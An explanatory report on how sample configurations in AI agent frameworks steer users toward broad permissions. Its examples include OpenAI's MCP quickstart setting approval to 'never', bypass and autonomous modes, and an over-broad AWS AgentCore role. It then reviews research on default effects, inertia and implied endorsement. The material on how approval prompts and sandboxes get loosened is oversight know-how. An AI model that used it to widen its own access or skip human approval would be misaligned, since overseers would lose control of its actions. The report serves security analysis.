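# How preset examples in agent frameworks steer which permissions users end up granting

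## What are preset examples, and how do they differ from built-in defaults?

An agent framework is software for building or running an AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a command shell, a file system or a web service. Agent frameworks include coding agents like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as well as the toolkits and programming interfaces companies use to build their own agents. Because an agent can delete files or send private records to an outside server, frameworks have permissions, which are settings that control what the agent may do and whether it must ask a person first.

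Framework documentation also usually includes preset examples, which are sample configurations such as a short program to paste, a settings file to adapt or a command that produces a working project. Many of them contain a permission. This may differ from the built-in default, which is the setting that applies when the user writes nothing. When it does, a user who pastes the example and a user who starts from an empty file end up with agents that have different permissions, even if neither thought about the choice.

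### What a permission controls

UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides on coding agents, distinguishes what an agent can touch from when it must ask for approval. A sandbox limits the files and network access available to the agent. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even when the agent is wrong about what a command will do. Approval settings control when the agent must ask. Codex has a separate setting for each. In Claude Code the two overlap, since some rules block a tool outright while others only determine whether the agent asks.

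Claude Code asks for permission through an approval prompt. For example, when it wants to run a project's tests with `npm test` in Manual mode, it stops, shows the command and offers answers including yes, no, and yes with "don't ask again" for commands of that form. According to Anthropic's documentation, this last answer saves an allow rule, a line in a settings file that lets a class of actions run without asking. The rule then applies to later sessions in the same repository. Users can also write or paste such rules themselves, along with "ask" rules that force a prompt and "deny" rules that block an action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

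A few characters can greatly change how much an allow rule covers. `Bash(git log *)` lets the agent read a project's history. `Bash(git *)` approves every command of the version-control program git, including the one that publishes code to a shared server, and `Bash` alone approves any shell command. A broad grant is a permission that covers far more than the task needs. It goes against least privilege, the security rule that a program should get only the access its task requires.

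A user can also turn off most approval prompts at once by choosing a bypass mode. Anthropic tells users to run Claude Code's bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers, where the agent can't cause damage. Auto mode is between bypass and Manual mode, with a second model reviewing the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic has made auto mode the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, which started in Manual mode on older versions. Existing examples don't change when the built-in default does. A settings file that selects Manual mode had no effect on the starting mode in those older versions, but on a current version it makes the agent ask for approval more often than it would without the file.

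An MCP server is a program that offers an agent additional tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that Anthropic created. The server may run on the user's device or on the internet, and its tools may search for, create or modify things. Once a user connects a server, the framework needs a rule for whether calls to those tools require approval.

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, includes an optional, experimental field called `allowed-tools`, where the skill's author lists tools that may run without approval. The sample value is `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, and in Claude Code's rule syntax the first item approves every git command. Claude Code limits these grants. They expire when the user sends the next message, and for a skill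 stored inside a project they take effect only after the user marks the folder as trusted. Anthropic still advises people to review a project's skills before trusting the project, because a skill's author can give the skill broad tool access.

### How a permission value reaches a user

A built-in default applies without the user doing or seeing anything. Installing Claude Code doesn't create a settings file, according to Anthropic, so a user who never makes one gets the values the developers chose.

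Examples in documentation reach only the people who copy them, and they vary a good deal in how far they depart from the default. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex sets the approval policy to `on-request` and the sandbox to `read-only`, and its comments label both values as defaults. On those two settings, a user who copies the file should end up where an empty file would have left them. (Even here there is some confusion about what the default is: the UT Austin slides give `workspace-write`, a wider setting, as the sandbox value on a fresh install. The two documents may describe different versions.)

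The files in Anthropic's *Example settings files* go a little further than the default. One developer's personal file approves running `git diff` and reading a single configuration file. A team's file approves the project's npm scripts, but forces a prompt before code goes to a shared server and blocks access to a folder of secrets. Anthropic says that "None of them is a recommended baseline", but invites readers to copy the parts they want.

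The most permissive example is the UT Austin instructor's own configuration, which the slides reproduce. It allows bare `Bash`, so every shell command runs without a prompt unless it matches one of about twenty deny rules. The instructor says this configuration is not a starting point, explains that habits such as committing work and reviewing changes make up for the loose settings, and gives students a separate, much narrower block to start from.

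Users can also end up with a permission without copying anything. A starter kit may generate a settings file or a cloud role when it sets up a project. Or a user may run an agent that somebody else configured, which comes with that person's choice of permission as well as their instructions and tools.

Several of these values can be present at once, so a framework needs a rule for which one counts. Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for an agent runner from the company known for software containers, sets one out in full. Each session runs in a "safety mode". The `strict` mode asks about every tool call, and `balanced` lets calls that the software classes as safe go ahead and asks about the rest. In `restricted` mode the safe calls run and everything else fails without a prompt, while `autonomous` runs everything. For a new session, the first source on this list that has a value decides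 the mode:

1. the `--safety` option on the command line;
2. the older `--yolo` option, which means `autonomous`;
3. an option in the user's saved shortcut for that agent;
4. the user's own settings file;
5. the mode that the agent's author declared for that particular agent;
6. the mode that the author declared for the whole configuration;
7. the built-in default, under which read-only tools run and everything else asks.

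The author's values apply only when the user has expressed no preference, which may be common. Docker warns that an author may declare `autonomous`, in which case a fresh session with a downloaded configuration runs every tool call without prompting the user. The cautious default, in seventh place, then never applies.

Documentation examples are not a separate source on the list. If a user pastes a line from a web page into a settings file, or copies a command that includes `--safety autonomous`, the value enters through one of the first four sources and counts as the user's own choice. The software cannot distinguish a pasted value from one the user considered, and it ranks both above the author's values and the built-in default.

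Docker combines rules differently from modes. It merges the user's rules with the author's, so an allow rule from either side approves a tool unless a deny rule matches. Allow rules also take priority over the mode, so an author's allow rule can suppress a prompt even when the user chose `strict` for the session. Docker's assurance that author defaults never outrank the user is accurate for modes, but users have to write deny rules to get the same protection against an author's allow rules.

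Claude Code gives first priority to an organisation's managed settings, followed by the command line, the user's private file for the project, the team's shared project file and, last, the user's general settings. A file that a colleague committed to the repository can therefore override a user's general settings, which is roughly the reverse of Docker's arrangement. As of version 2.1.257, the shared file can no longer switch on bypass mode. It can't switch on auto mode either, but it can still add allow rules, which join the user's own once the user trusts the folder.

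### OpenAI's MCP guide

The gap between an example and a default is easiest to see in a case where one company wrote both. OpenAI's Responses API is the interface through which developers' programs send requests to its models, and OpenAI publishes a guide to connecting those models to MCP servers. By default, the API requests approval before it shares any data with such a server. The quickstart near the top of the guide switches that off. Shortened, its configuration looks like this:

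```json
{
  "type": "mcp",
  "server_label": "openai_docs",
  "server_url": "<address of the server>",
  "require_approval": "never"
}
```

The example searches OpenAI's own documentation for pages on streaming. Its last line skips approvals because, as OpenAI explains directly above the code, the server needs no login and offers only read-only tools on public documentation. In the same sentence, OpenAI tells readers to use approvals when they share sensitive data. Skipping approvals is reasonable for this server and query.

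Deleting the `require_approval` line restores the built-in default. The model still chooses a search tool, but instead of running it, the API returns an approval request with the tool's name and arguments. The developer's program has to show this request to a person, or decide by some rule of its own, and then send a second request with the answer. Each approval covers one call, so another search requires a new approval. With the line in place, the API calls the server itself and returns the finished answer in a single response.

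The quickstart's sample program sends one request and prints the reply. Without the line, it would presumably stop at the approval request with no answer to print, and the example would need more code to handle it. OpenAI doesn't mention brevity as a reason, although elsewhere in the guide it names lower latency as the benefit of skipping approvals. The permissive value still makes the shortest working program, and most quickstart writers are probably under similar pressure to keep their examples short.

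`require_approval` also has an intermediate option, a list of tools that can skip approval while the rest still require it. A separate setting, `allowed_tools`, limits which of a server's tools the model can use. The guide's example of `allowed_tools` imports a single search tool and still sets `require_approval` to `"never"`.

Nothing in the line restricts it to a documentation server. If a developer pastes the block and changes only the address to point to a company's customer records, the model can call every tool on the new server without approval. The pasted block doesn't include the web page's explanation that justified the value.

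OpenAI's own guide also sets `require_approval` to `"never"` in a later example, where it is less suitable. The example uses a connector, a ready-made link to a third-party service, to ask what is on the user's Google Calendar that day. The quickstart's justification doesn't apply here, because a calendar is private and this connector needs an access token, and OpenAI gives no separate justification. The risk is limited because the calendar tools that OpenAI lists only read events, and OpenAI has since moved the example under "Legacy connectors", a feature it is withdrawing for models released after September 1, 2026. But OpenAI warns further down the guide that connectors can give models access to sensitive data.

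The habit goes back at least to OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* (2025). OpenAI describes pausing for approval as the default, which developers can disable once they trust the server, but every MCP example in the guide sets approval to `"never"`. In one example, a shopping assistant is asked only to find a pair of women's shoes, but it can also update the customer's cart without approval. OpenAI suggests in the same guide that developers may want to leave out tools that can write data. Updating a cart carries little risk, but the example grants more permission than its task requires, and a developer who adapts it for payments would have to notice the excess to avoid copying it.

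### The AgentCore starter toolkit

In one case, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the user doesn't paste any permissions. AWS's Bedrock AgentCore service hosts agents, and its starter toolkit is a command-line program that sets up what an agent needs there, including an execution role. This role is an identity in the cloud account, with a policy that lists which actions the agent may take on which resources. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit creates the role automatically when the user runs the configuration command without naming an existing one.

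Unit 42, the security research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that the policy the toolkit generated gave access to resources across the whole account, because it used a wildcard where it could have named the new agent's own resources. The role could read the stored memory of every AgentCore agent in the account, use any code interpreter and start any other agent. It could also download container images from any repository in the account, including those unrelated to agents.

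Unit 42 reported this to AWS on November 17, 2025. AWS replied that the generated roles depart from least privilege and "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to its documentation. AWS's toolkit documentation includes a narrower sample policy for production that names a single repository, but users had to write it into a role and supply that role themselves. *Get started with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starter toolkit* could also be misunderstood, because it labelled the default way of deploying an agent "recommended" and suitable for production. The label referred to how the toolkit built and hosted the software, not to the role, but a user who followed the default commands got the generated role as well.

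AWS now directs new projects to a successor, the AgentCore CLI, and has attached a similar warning to the policies that tool creates. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* currently limits broad deployment permissions to development and testing, and calls for custom policies in production. On the same page, the sample role for agents that run from container images still covers every repository in the account. Unit 42's findings show how much the generated role allowed, but not how many users kept it for live systems.

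### When an example counts as a default

An example that grants broader permissions than the built-in default may have no influence on what users choose. Developers might read it and write their own value. Or they might have switched approvals off even without the example, because nobody is there to answer prompts when a program runs overnight. So a match between users' settings and the example is weak evidence that the example caused those settings.

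By a stricter test, a preset example is a de facto default if changing it changes the permissions users end up granting, while the built-in default and available options stay the same. Suppose half of new readers of the OpenAI quickstart saw `require_approval` set to `"never"` and the other half saw a list that exempts one search tool, with the rest of the guide and the API unchanged. If both groups' programs later granted the same permissions, the line would be only an illustration. If the first group skipped approvals more often, the line would be working as a default, and the difference between the groups would be the example effect. No framework vendor appears to have published such a comparison, and whether users copy these values at all is a separate question of fact.

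Measuring the effect of an example requires holding the built-in default fixed, because vendors sometimes change the default too. When Anthropic moved Claude Code's starting mode from Manual to auto, users' effective permissions could shift even if no one edited an example, and a before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the new default with the effect of any change to the examples. The available options also have to stay fixed. If a vendor rewrites an example in the same release that adds a convenient per-tool setting, users may adopt the setting because it is now available rather than because the example changed.

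"What users end up granting" refers to the permission in force after all the layers combine, which can differ from the text in a file. A pasted allow rule in Docker's system does nothing if a deny rule matches the same call. A pasted line that turns on bypass mode works in a user's personal Claude Code file but has no effect in a project file. In both cases, counting the files that contain a risky line would overstate what users have granted.

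The AgentCore role is hard to classify with this test. The toolkit applies it when the user names no role, so it is a built-in default, even though it comes from a template and the user can open and edit the resulting policy. Changing the template would change the default. If users keep the generated role, that is evidence about how ordinary defaults influence them. The quickstart raises the harder question of whether a line that users must copy themselves can have a similar influence.

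## How strongly do defaults hold people, and how much of that is effort?

Much of the best evidence on how firmly people stick to defaults comes from American workplace pensions. In a 401(k) retirement plan, an employee contributes part of their pay, and the employer often adds a matching contribution. Traditionally, employees had to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up and picks a contribution rate and an investment fund, but they can change either or leave the plan. Employees have the same options under both arrangements, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the default.

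### Automatic enrolment

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement plan, with 3% of their pay going into a money market fund, a low-risk, low-return investment. They compared these employees with those hired earlier. Fifteen months after the change, participation among new employees was 48 percentage points higher, according to a later summary by Choi, Laibson, Madrian and colleagues. Across the whole company it was only 11 points higher, because longer-serving staff stayed under the old rules.

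The default also affected how people saved. Many of the new participants kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that few employees had picked when they had to sign up themselves. Some of them would presumably have joined anyway and chosen a higher rate or another fund, so the default probably held some employees at a low rate even as it brought others into the plan. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia, the tendency to keep a current setting even when another would suit you better, and partly to employees reading the default as investment advice.

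Defaults have a much smaller effect on what people eventually save than on participation after fifteen months. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same savings by the time the employee left the firm, after subtracting any cash withdrawn on leaving.

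When Choi and colleagues extrapolated from the first year of employment, much as the early research had done, they got an average increase in saving of 2.6% of income. Their full calculation gave 0.6%. Automatic enrolment alone also raised saving by 0.6% of income, adding yearly contribution increases to existing automatic enrolment raised it by 0.2%, and introducing both together raised it by 0.8%. They acknowledge that nine firms is a small sample, but they found signs that the effect also shrinks over time in much larger sets of pension records.

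Part of the shrinkage is specific to pensions, because many employees leave before they have earned the right to keep the employer's contributions, and leavers cash out 42% of their balances. The rest comes from how people treat defaults. Employees who had to sign up did so over time and raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically, which closed much of the gap. Choi and colleagues cite Choukhmane (2024), who found that in 46 plans automatic enrolment stopped adding to the total contributions of workers who stayed at the firm after their first year.

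People also turned down defaults more often than earlier research had suggested. In 21 firms that automatically increased employees' pension contributions, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Records from Vanguard, a large pension administrator, show acceptance of about 60%. Choi and colleagues suspect that the dates of the increases were more noticeable to employees at the 21 firms. If so, people are less likely to keep a default when they notice it.

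The same catching-up could happen with preset examples. Suppose some users copy a broad permission from an example, while others start with a narrow one and gradually widen it. After a few months, the two groups could have similar permissions even though nobody in the first group ever changed a setting. A comparison in the first week would then find a large example effect, while a later one would find very little.

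### Averages across many studies

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Every study compared an opt-out condition, where the option was pre-selected, with an opt-in condition, where people had to choose it. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a two-option choice, pre-selecting an option raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

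The statistic d (Cohen's d) puts results from different scales on a common one. For a quantity such as the amount donated, it is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If amounts follow a bell curve, a d of 0.68 means that the average person in the opt-out group gives more than about 75% of the opt-in group. For a two-option choice, Jachimowicz and colleagues used an arcsine transformation, which in its usual form is

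d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the option under opt-out and opt-in. This stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 5% to 32% gives a d of about 0.75, while a rise of the same 27 points from 36.5% to 63.5% gives about 0.55.

Results vary widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake of the pre-selected option. Jachimowicz and colleagues report an I² of 98%, so nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in who took part. I² doesn't measure how wide the spread is, and it tends to be high when samples are large. The confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83 is for the average effect, and the effect in a new setting could easily fall outside it.

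Defaults worked better in consumer choices and worse in environmental ones. They also worked better when people could take them as a recommendation or as something they already had. Jachimowicz and colleagues considered ease, the effort a default saves, as a third mechanism, but it isn't among the factors they report as making defaults more effective. That is weak evidence against effort as an explanation, because the studies they compared differed in many other ways.

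Publication bias could also make the average published effect too large, if journals prefer striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this by looking for gaps in the distribution of results. This suggested that eight studies were missing, mostly ones with large effects, and filling them in raised the average to 0.80. A second test found no significant asymmetry. They advise caution about these checks, because the second test is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

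The dispute is sharper over nudges, the wider family of techniques that change how a choice is presented without removing any options. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 440 results from over 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43, which *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, calls small to medium. They also reported moderate publication bias. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of that bias, and concluded that no evidence of an effect remained. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also interpreted the data much less favourably than Mertens and colleagues did.

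Such corrections can go wrong too, because a false assumption about the amount of bias produces a false estimate, as *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* points out. DellaVigna and Linos avoided this problem by comparing trials in academic journals with the complete records of two organisations that run nudge trials for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the organisations' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the difference to selective publication and small academic samples.

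These figures cover all kinds of nudges, including reminders and reworded letters. Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average of 0.68 for defaults alone, which is higher than the 0.43 for nudges in general, though the two analyses drew on different sets of studies. Individual field experiments confirm that defaults can have large effects, but the dispute is a good reason not to use 27 points as a forecast for an untested setting.

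### The effort account

The most obvious explanation for inertia is effort, meaning the time and thought needed to change a setting. In the simplest version, people keep their current setting if switching would take more effort than the gain is worth. Choukhmane's model of pension saving works this way, with a cost of $250 each time a worker joins a plan, leaves it or changes the contribution rate. New employees gain little by joining early, since they may leave the job before they can keep the employer's contributions. So the $250 is enough to keep them out of a plan they would have to join, and in a plan that has already enrolled them.

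For other workers, the losses seem too large to be explained by the effort of filling in a form. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, cite an estimate that a worker earning $40,000 whose employer adds 50 cents to each dollar saved gives up $1,200 by staying at a default contribution of zero.

Blumenstock and colleagues use a model, based on earlier work by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in which a much smaller cost can hold people for a long time. Let c be the effort of switching and v the gain, which always comes later. The person multiplies anything in the future by β (beta). When β is below 1 the person has present bias, an extra preference for whatever happens now. Seen from today, the two options are worth:

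- switching today: βv − c
- switching tomorrow: β(v − c)

People weigh the effort of switching in full if they do it now, but discount it, as they do the gain, if they put it off. If they had to choose between switching today and never switching, they would switch whenever the discounted gain, βv, exceeded the effort, c.

Suppose the effort is 30, the gain is 50 and β is 0.5. Switching today takes 30 of effort for a gain that feels like 25, so it isn't worth doing. Switching tomorrow looks worth 0.5 × (50 − 30) = 10, so the person plans to do it then. But when tomorrow comes, the gain again feels smaller than the effort, and the person puts it off another day. They can go on meaning to switch for years. Someone with a β of 1 would value the switch at 20 on any day and so wouldn't have this reason to delay.

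Making the task easier may not be enough. If the effort falls to 20, switching today is worth 5, so the person would switch if today were the only chance. But switching tomorrow looks worth 15, so the person still waits unless waiting has a downside. A deadline would help by ruling out switching tomorrow. Removing the effort altogether would also help, because switching today and switching tomorrow would then look equally good.

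The person keeps postponing forever only if they are also naive, meaning they expect to have no present bias tomorrow. Someone with the same numbers who correctly predicts their own present bias would also decline to switch at a cost of 30, but would not expect to switch the next day.

### A savings experiment in Afghanistan

Blumenstock and colleagues tested these explanations with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Each employee got a savings account linked to their salary. A lottery set the default contribution at either 0% or 5% of salary, and also decided whether the employer would add nothing, 25% or 50% to whatever the employee saved. Employees could choose any contribution up to 10%, and could change it by contacting the personnel department in person or by phone, email or text message. After two paydays, these shares were contributing:

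| Employer's addition | Default of 0% | Default of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% |

On average, the 5% default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% employer match. The effect shrank from 47 points with no match to 29 with the largest, which fits the effort account, since a larger match gives people more reason to act. Still, nearly half of the employees changed their contribution during the six months, most of them in the first three weeks.

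The lottery made it clear that neither default was the employer's advice, and Blumenstock and colleagues then examined why the remaining people kept theirs. Switching took little mechanical effort, and in surveys most employees said they understood how the account worked. Forgetting didn't seem to explain much either. Some employees received text messages with their current rate and the number to call to change it, but only 6 of 224 did so. Monthly phone surveys about employees' finances, which also reminded them of the account, led 3 of 441 to switch.

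Offering a financial consultation by phone did better. Of the 469 employees chosen for the offer, 54 switched, and 47 of those had asked during the call for help calculating how much they would save at different rates. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the thought needed to choose a rate. The employees who asked for help may already have been more inclined to switch, so this comparison doesn't prove that the calculations caused them to. Nearly nine in ten of those chosen for the offer didn't switch, even though help with the calculations was available.

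There is also some evidence of procrastination. The researchers measured each employee's β with choices between real payments at different dates. Employees at the 90th percentile of β were 9 percentage points less likely to be at their default than those at the 10th. In a more direct test, the researchers offered some employees an immediate consultation and others the same consultation a week later. Acceptance was 73% for the immediate call and 79% for the later one, a difference that could be due to chance. The delay seemed to matter more to employees with present bias, but that result was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for other differences between employees.

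The end of the trial also helps show how much of the effect was inertia. Roshan stopped contributing for all employees and asked each one whether to continue saving, so nobody could keep a setting by doing nothing. Among employees who had never received employer contributions, 34% of those with the 0% default chose to save, compared with 50% of those with the 5% default. The gap between the two groups fell from 47 points to 16. Only 1% of the 0% default group had been saving before, so many employees who had stayed at zero were willing to save when asked.

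The remaining 16 points can't come from the effort of switching, because both groups had to answer the same question. Six months under the 5% default had changed what some employees wanted. Blumenstock and colleagues found that employees who started with it had come to see saving as more important and were less likely to think they couldn't afford it.

### An experiment with search engines

Changing a browser's search engine takes much less thought than planning one's savings. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, paid American desktop users to install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final sample was 1,461 people, of whom 96% were using Google. The researchers divided the Google users at random into groups, including these:

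- One group had to state which search engine they wanted as their default, and then got instructions for setting it.
- Another got an offer of $10 to make Bing, Microsoft's search engine, their default for two days. After that they heard nothing more about it.
- Others got an offer of money to use Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose again.

Only 1.2% of people who had never left Google moved to Bing when they had to choose. Of those given the two-day offer, 81% accepted. They could return to Google by changing one browser setting, yet among the people who had switched, Bing's share of searches was still 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

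In a survey of those who stayed with Bing, 38% said they wanted to keep using it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. The two-week groups provide clearer evidence that some people came to like Bing, because everyone in them had to choose at the end. A third of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing, though hardly anyone had chosen it before trying it.

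Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all the groups to separate the causes. They estimated the effort cost of switching at less than one cent per two-week period, and found that 34% of users were permanently inattentive, meaning they never reconsidered their search engine. The other users had an 82% chance of considering it in any two weeks. The estimated effort cost is so low because very few people in the first group switched, even though many users were close to indifferent. An offer of just $1 moved Bing's share to 31%, so even a modest switching cost should have kept some people who slightly preferred Bing from using it, and those people would have switched in the first group.

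The 34% figure depends more heavily on the model. The model leaves out present bias, so a person who means to switch back every evening and never does would count as inattentive. That person's search log would look the same as that of someone who never thinks about switching back, and the survey doesn't help much, because people often describe procrastination as "forgot" or "too much effort." Allcott and colleagues also studied only desktop users from a paid survey panel, and note that switching may be harder on phones.

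In both experiments, the mechanical effort of changing a setting explains little of why people keep defaults. The findings on attention differ, perhaps because the decisions are so different. Afghan employees who got a reminder still had to work out how much to save, whereas someone who remembers that they prefer Google already knows what to do.

### Effort and attention with a pasted permission

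Choosing an agent's permissions is probably more like the savings decision. Editing a line in a settings file takes seconds, but choosing a narrower value takes thought. To replace `"never"` in OpenAI's MCP quickstart with a list of tools that may skip approval, a developer has to find out what each tool does and which ones are safe. The developer makes that effort now, but benefits later, and only if the agent would otherwise have done harm. On the present-bias model, a developer could sincerely plan to narrow the permission before launch and keep postponing it. None of these experiments involved developers or permissions, so this is only a prediction.

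Users probably notice narrow permissions more than broad ones. A narrow permission produces approval prompts that remind the user the setting exists, while a broad one produces none, so nothing leads the user to reconsider it. If inattention is as common among developers as Allcott and colleagues found among search users, developers should be less likely to change a broad permission than a narrow one once it is in the file.

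Automatic enrolment applied to every new employee who did nothing, but a preset example affects only users who copy it into their own file. If, hypothetically, 30% of new users paste in a broad permission and half of them would have granted it anyway, the example has changed the settings of only 15% of new users, even if nobody ever edits the line. Inertia can preserve this effect, but its size depends on how many people copy the example and what they would have done otherwise. The research on pensions and search engines can't show either.

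## When do people read a preset as advice?

Inertia can explain why a permission stays in a user's file, but not why a developer with an empty file would type in the value from an example. Madrian and Shea's other explanation, that some employees took the pension default for investment advice, could explain this. Part of their evidence came from existing employees, whom the new default didn't cover. Inertia would have left their decisions about joining the plan and where to invest unchanged, but those decisions changed after the company introduced the new default.

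Implied endorsement is the inference that whoever chose a preset recommends it. It can affect users' behaviour only if users believe that people who set defaults tend to choose options they themselves favour, and it is sound only if that belief is true.

### The experiments on implied endorsement

*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. In one experiment, people who were more willing to donate their organs were also more likely to think that others should donate and that enrolment as a donor should be the default.

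Two other experiments tested what people infer from a default set by policymakers, for organ donation in one and a retirement plan in the other. Participants inferred whether the policymakers would want to enrol themselves and whether they thought other people should. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that defaults work partly because they reveal the attitudes of the people who set them.

*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, confirmed the findings of these three experiments and added a control condition with no default. Participants still made inferences about the policymakers' attitudes, and they saw having no default as more similar to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling. A preset that makes something happen may therefore look more like a deliberate recommendation than one that changes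 nothing.

There is less evidence on how much of a default's effect comes from this inference. *Choice architecture 2.0* (Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox, 2017) cites a field study in which about a third of the employees who kept a default retirement plan said they did so because they believed it was recommended. These explanations may be inaccurate, since people don't always know why they did something.

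*Default as advice?* (2021) reports a Dutch survey experiment designed to separate the effect of implied advice from the other effects of preselection. In it, 1,076 people made hypothetical choices about their pension fund's policies on sustainable investment and interest-rate risk. Preselecting an option raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points, from a baseline of 45% to 50%. Without the implied advice, preselection raised it by 11 to 22 points. The effect was smaller without the advice in every comparison, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Much of the effect therefore remained without the advice, although the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects where endorsement played a part.

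The inference also assumes that people set the defaults they favour, which is not always true. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes an experiment in which Margaret Neale and three colleagues tested whether people who want to influence others use defaults to do it. The researchers found that the common assumption that they do is wrong, and called the pattern "default neglect". People may therefore read a preset as a recommendation when the person who chose it didn't intend one.

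### Advice during an active decision

Inertia affects people who do nothing, but advice can also influence people who are actively choosing, because it changes what they think the right answer is. For example, credit card holders have to decide how much to pay each month. According to Krijnen and colleagues, showing them the minimum repayment may have led them to pay less, and one explanation is that they took the number as a suggestion.

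Research on charitable giving tests this explanation more directly. Donors who see a low reference amount can give less on average than donors who see none. Krijnen and colleagues report that, in online follow-up studies, this effect was stronger when the researchers presented the amount as a suggestion than when they said they had picked it at random. The amount was the same, so the difference must come from what people thought it meant.

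Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, describes a similar case in which researchers asked tourists in Indonesia to donate to a conservation group. Some got a blank space for the amount. Others saw a proposed donation of 10,000 rupiah and were asked either whether they agreed to give it or whether they did not agree. Lemken judges that proposing an amount mattered more than the wording of the question.

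*Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (2015), by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, reports an experiment in which a default could influence people almost only as advice. The experiment put 288 participants into new pairs in each of 50 rounds. One person in each pair saw either two or five cards from a set of nine and had to decide whether the set held more red or more black cards. The other person got a separate clue, which was right 80% of the time, and set one colour as the default. Rejecting the default took only a click and a choice between the two colours, so effort could explain very little of why people kept it.

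How much a default should count in such a game depends on how the setter chooses it:

odds that the default is right = (chance of this default if it is right ÷ chance of this default if it is wrong) × odds from your own information

A setter who honestly passes on the clue chooses the right colour 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, so the first term is 80 ÷ 20, or 4. Suppose your own cards point to the other colour, and cards like yours are right 69% of the time. From your cards alone, the odds that the default is right are 0.31 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.45. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1.8 to 1, a 64% chance that the default is right, so accepting it is the better choice. If cards like yours are right 94% of the time, the default has only about a 20% chance of being right, and rejecting it is better. If the setter always picks red, whatever the clue, the first term is 1 and you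 learn nothing from the default.

The researchers varied the setters' incentives. In one version, setters earned money when the other person was right. In another, they earned money only when the other person chose red. In a mixed version, half the setters had each incentive, and the other person couldn't tell which one their setter had.

| Setter's incentive | Default matched the setter's clue | Other person accepted the default |
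|---|---|---|
| Other person is right | 98% | 90% |
| Mixed | 75% | 74% |
| Other person chooses red | 56% | 58% |

The acceptance rates overstate the influence of the defaults. Someone who ignored the default would still have matched it about half the time in the last version, and about 60% of the time in the first version because both people had clues about the same cards. Still, people with weak or moderate information relied heavily on defaults in the first two versions.

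Altmann and colleagues later found, in *Communicating Through Defaults* (2025), that people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. A preset example that the user must copy is arguably closer to advice than to a default, since nothing happens until the user acts. If so, it might influence the decision less than a built-in default with the same value.

### Distrust, expertise and strong preferences

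The card experiment also shows that people accept fewer defaults when they doubt the setter's motives. Brown and Krishna (2004), in *The Skeptical Shopper*, had already argued that consumers use "marketplace metacognition", their understanding of how sellers behave, to interpret defaults. In two experiments, they found that this understanding could reverse a default's effect as well as change its size. For example, a customer who thinks a company preselected an expensive package to make more money may reject it because it was preselected.

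In 2016, the Dutch House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to treat residents as organ donors unless they opted out. The following month, before the bill had become law, the number of people registering as non-donors rose to roughly 40 times its previous level. Some of these people had earlier agreed to donate. Krijnen and colleagues think many residents saw the change as coercion and responded with reactance, the psychological term for resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom to choose. The increase was temporary, and publicity may have contributed to it by reminding people who already objected to donation to register.

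Refusals also rose in Virginia and Texas in the early 1990s, when the states began requiring people applying for or renewing a driving licence to state a preference on organ donation. That policy had no default, so reactance isn't specific to presets. Krijnen and colleagues expect reactance mostly when people care a great deal about the decision or distrust whoever designed the choice.

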